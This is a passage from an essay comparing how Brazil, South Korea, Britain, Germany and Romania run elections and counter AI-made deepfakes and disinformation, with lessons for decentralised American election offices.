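Compliance with the rules was patchy. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026), the fact-checking organisation Lupa counted 1,423 AI-made election posts between August 16 and October 24, and 54% had no label. In the United States, 73% of the AI campaign ads that researchers found in 2026 had no disclosure. The gap may reflect Brazil's national rule, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because one covers posts and the other paid advertising. Lupa may also have missed some unlabelled posts, which are harder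 to recognise as AI-made.

On October 25 Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Flávio Bolsonaro by more than four million votes. Europa Press' *Flávio Bolsonaro rechaza los resultados electorales en Brasil* (2026) reported that Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would seek to annul the election. His main complaint was about voting hours, not AI. After both campaigns said that voters were struggling to reach polling stations, the Supreme Federal Court extended voting by two hours. Bolsonaro objected that officials treated voters unequally by announcing the extension only after the normal closing time. Xinhua's *Brazil's electoral court chief says elections complied with law, constitution* (2026) cites Brazilian media reports that only about 34,300 people voted in the extra time, less than 1% of Lula's margin.

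A single national order thus became a grievance for the whole country. In the United States, a judge usually extends voting at particular polling places, which limits how many votes anyone can dispute. Westchester's scanner fault shows, however, that a local problem can still contribute to a national story.

Brazil's authorities had good evidence against the fraud claims. Gilmar Mendes, a Supreme Federal Court justice, cited audits in every state and 179 observers from the Organization of American States (*Brazil Justice Rejects Election Fraud Claims*, The Rio Times, 2026). But Mendes sits on the court whose order Bolsonaro was contesting, so he was unlikely to persuade Bolsonaro's supporters. *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* (Capoccia, 2026) lists false claims about the reliability of the vote and AI avatars posing as analysts among the campaign's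 problems. Brazil had central staff, strong legal powers and a well-known authority, but could not get the loser to accept the result.

### South Korea

South Korea's National Election Commission runs every election and enforces campaign law. Since January 2024, the law has banned realistic AI-made video, images and audio in campaigning during the 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled. Before those 90 days, campaigners may use them but must label them. Breaking the ban can bring up to seven years in prison. The commission's monitors look for suspicious posts, run them through detection software and ask outside experts about the difficult ones. The commission can then require a platform to delete a post, though the platform may object.

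The commission found 388 violations before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and 10,510 before the presidential election of June 2025, about 27 times as many. Some of the increase came from the greater attention a presidential race attracts and from the monitors' added experience. The 2025 total averages about 175 posts a day over the 60-day campaign, and an office like Panton's could not have checked even one day's worth. The ban applied again from March 5, 2026, before the local elections of June 3.

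Finding so many posts shows that the team can work at scale, but how many it missed is unknown. The large number of posts also suggests that the threat of prison did not deter most people, or that many did not know the rule. Deleting a fake once it is detected still limits how long it circulates.

The commission's central role has also made it a target, and a single attack on a central body can threaten elections everywhere in a country. In October 2023 the country's intelligence service reported that hackers could get into the commission's voter registration and vote-counting systems. The commission replied that nobody could change a result without help from many insiders, and that the paper ballots would still exist. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the commission's offices, later citing suspicions about the security of its systems. South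 Korea's institutions withstood the attack. Parliament impeached Yoon, and the runner-up in the election to replace him, Kim Moon-soo, conceded to Lee Jae-myung.

### The United Kingdom and Germany

British returning officers run elections locally. The Electoral Commission regulates campaign finance and publishes guidance, but it can direct returning officers only in referendums, as it did in 2011, and it cannot order a platform to remove a deepfake. The commission planned to test detection software with the Home Office, the interior ministry, at the May 2026 elections. If the software found a fake, officials could warn the public, inform the police and ask the platform to act.

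This pilot pools expertise without centralising the vote, so a returning officer can benefit from a warning without owning or understanding the software. In the 2024 general election, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 16 viral pieces of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes and found no evidence that they changed the result. A small national team could have handled that many, though the institute counted only fakes that had gone viral.

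Germany offers the closest comparison with the United States. Municipalities register voters and count ballots, while state and federal returning officers supervise them. Shortly before the parliamentary election of February 23, 2025, one video appeared to show ballot papers from Leipzig that left out the far-right party AfD, and another showed somebody shredding postal votes for the AfD in Hamburg. Local election authorities called the ballots forgeries. Two days before the vote, the federal interior ministry said its security agencies had evidence that the videos were part of a Russian influence operation.

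Researchers blamed the same Russian network, which they call Storm-1516, for the fake Bucks County video in 2024. Neither case is known to have involved AI, and in both, federal agencies named the source after local officials had denied the story. The defence needed both levels because Leipzig officials could recognise their own ballots but could not trace a Russian network, and the interior ministry would have been far less convincing if Leipzig had said nothing.

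German officials had no power to take the videos down, but they could correct the record and complain to platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to reduce risks to elections. The main dispute after the vote was about ordinary counting, where careful municipal work mattered much more than any deepfake detector. A small party, the BSW, fell fewer than 10,000 votes short of the 5% it needed to enter parliament and demanded a recount.

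### Romania

Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with about 23% of the vote. He was a far-right candidate who had polled in single figures and declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6. Romania had a permanent national election authority and a central bureau of judges and party representatives, but neither stopped the campaign that alarmed the court.

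In its ruling, the court criticised undeclared campaign money and the hidden use of digital technology and artificial intelligence. But the declassified intelligence reports describe more familiar tactics, including about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote and paid influencers promoting Georgescu. TikTok denied giving him special treatment. None of these tactics requires generative AI, though it could have written comments for the accounts. Romanian journalists later reported that the mainstream National Liberal Party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns, which ended up helping Georgescu. This makes it less certain that a single foreign operation was responsible.

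The intelligence services also recorded more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems, but the court did not find that anyone had altered the count. The weak points were campaign finance and the platform's ranking of videos, and no village election office could have changed either. In January 2025 the government gave the central bureau more powers, including the power to issue orders that platforms must carry out within five hours. Nicușor Dan won the repeat election in May. His opponent, George Simion, conceded and then asked the Constitutional Court to annul that result too, but the court refused.

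Romania is the clearest case against the claim that local capacity is always the binding constraint, because more municipal staff would hardly have helped there. But it is not evidence that central authorities defend elections better.

### Staff, legal power and trust

Centralisation can give a country pooled expert staff, an official body with legal power over content, and a single source that most people believe. The five countries have different combinations of these advantages.

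Pooled staff seem to be the most useful feature of a central election system and the easiest to separate from the others. South Korea's monitors, Britain's pilot and Germany's government unit on foreign manipulation all spread the cost of rare skills over a whole country, and in Britain and Germany local officials still run the vote. Shared network sensors succeeded in the United States because of the same economy of scale.

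The legal power to order removals helps once somebody has found a fake, the law clearly covers it and the platform complies. Brazil had trouble with all three. Removal also does little about claims that don't depend on a particular video, such as Flávio Bolsonaro's complaint about voting hours. A separate regulator or an ordinary court could hold this power instead of the body that counts the votes.

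Creating a national election authority by law does not make voters trust it. Journalists can find and contact one national authority more easily than 10,000 local ones, but its mistakes affect the whole country and it has opponents nationwide. James and Garnett found that elections in divided countries tend to be harder to run, even with the same capacity. Brazil's election authority is highly capable, but it may have a harder job than its counterparts in Denmark or Finland because Brazilian politics is bitterly divided.

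### The case against removal powers

Critics of removal orders argue that officials who can delete false speech will sometimes delete true speech, satire or opinion, and that fear of punishment will stop other people from speaking. They also argue that the power may fall to a few officials with an interest in the election's outcome.

The first problem is hard to avoid at scale. If, for example, South Korea's monitors were right about 95% of the 10,510 posts they flagged in 2025, they were wrong about roughly 525. Banning even labelled deepfakes in the last 90 days before an election also leaves little room for parody when voters pay most attention. Korean authorities have also stretched the definition of a deepfake. In February 2024 the communications standards regulator ordered a satirical clip blocked, though it was a re-edit of one of Yoon's own speeches that didn't require AI. Nobody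 can measure the chilling effect, because there is no way to know how many jokes and criticisms people never posted.

Brazil is the clearest example of the second worry. In October 2022, between the two rounds of a presidential election, the TSE gave itself the power to have false election claims removed within two hours, and to extend an order to identical copies without a new case. The prosecutor general, Augusto Aras, challenged this as censorship. The Supreme Federal Court refused to suspend the rule, reasoning that freedom of expression does not protect disinformation that undermines an election. But three of the TSE's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Federal Court, so the review was not fully independent. The TSE also judges cases under the rules it writes. According to Richter (2026), in *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições*, its members met behind closed doors in August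 2026 to discuss how to treat deepfakes and made no official statement.

The same small group can block whole platforms as well as individual posts. In August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, who had led the TSE until that June, used his position on the Supreme Federal Court to suspend X across Brazil after the company ignored orders to block accounts and had no legal representative in the country. A panel of the court agreed unanimously. The suspension lasted until October 8, two days after the first round of the municipal elections. It probably kept some false claims from voters, but it also cut off millions of users who had broken no rule.

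Courts elsewhere have sometimes set limits. In 2021 South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that made news websites verify the real names of people who commented on elections, because it restricted anonymous speech too broadly. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, criticized Romania's annulment, saying that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, under clear rules, and not on classified intelligence alone. Two months later the European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint, ruling that the right he relied on does not cover presidential elections. It did not decide whether the annulment was justified.

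After chaos at Berlin polling stations in 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered a repeat of the parliamentary vote in only 455 of the city's 2,256 precincts. The court was able to limit the repeat because officials could identify the precincts where voting had gone wrong. Romania's court had no comparable option because it could not identify whose votes TikTok had changed. Records kept by local offices can therefore make a remedy more proportionate, but only when the harm happened at the polling place.

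### The limits of five cases

Five countries are too few to show whether centralisation works. Pooled staff, removal power and a trusted voice can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and countries also differ in wealth, polarisation and how often foreign governments attack. Each election is also a single event, so the comparison would look quite different if Lula had won by 50 votes or Kim Moon-soo had refused to concede, even with the same defences.

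The results are also poor measures of defence. Whether a loser concedes depends on character, party and the size of the defeat. The five countries are well known partly because something happened in them, while a quiet election in a small country with an excellent authority attracts few reporters. Phishing often goes unseen in small American offices, whereas removal counts can make deepfakes seem more common in countries that look harder for them. South Korea's count is high partly because it employs people to find them.

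Comparisons within one country would be more convincing, because the law and the national mood are the same. Research by Alistair Clark on British local government, which James and Garnett cite, found that spending on running elections can affect how well local officials perform. That supports investing in local offices for ordinary administration, but it doesn't show how much the same money would achieve against an AI-made video.

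### What a decentralised country could copy

American states could pool staff in this way without taking over any county's election. A state, or several states together, could employ a small team to watch for fakes about any of their counties, test them and warn the county's election office. The team would also need to give the office contacts at the platforms, which small offices lack. It would probably find far fewer cases than South Korea's team, because it would look only for false claims about voting and counting, which an election office can properly answer.

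States could also borrow the useful part of Britain's 2011 experiment by asking every county to confirm a few steps where a mistake would be serious, such as testing the scanners with the final printed ballots, and calling the counties that do not reply. The form has to be short. One British official said the longest checklist took about 20 minutes, which would be 8% of a week's election work for a clerk who spends four hours a week on it. States would not need to issue directions about staffing or printers, which caused much of the resentment.

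Germany's division of labour is easy to copy because it mostly requires an agreement made in advance. The local office says whether the ballot is genuine, the state repeats the answer, and whoever has the intelligence names the source. American officials did almost exactly this in October 2024, but later federal cuts have weakened their ability to name the source more than their ability to check the ballot.

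Removal powers would be much harder to transfer to the United States, since the First Amendment and Section 230 block most of what Brazil and South Korea do. Brazil's experience suggests that the United States would gain less from these powers than their supporters hope. The United States also has 10,000 election offices, so no single national source can speak for all of them. German municipalities managed without such a source in 2025 because people could check with the city concerned, as they could with Leipzig when a video showed its ballots.
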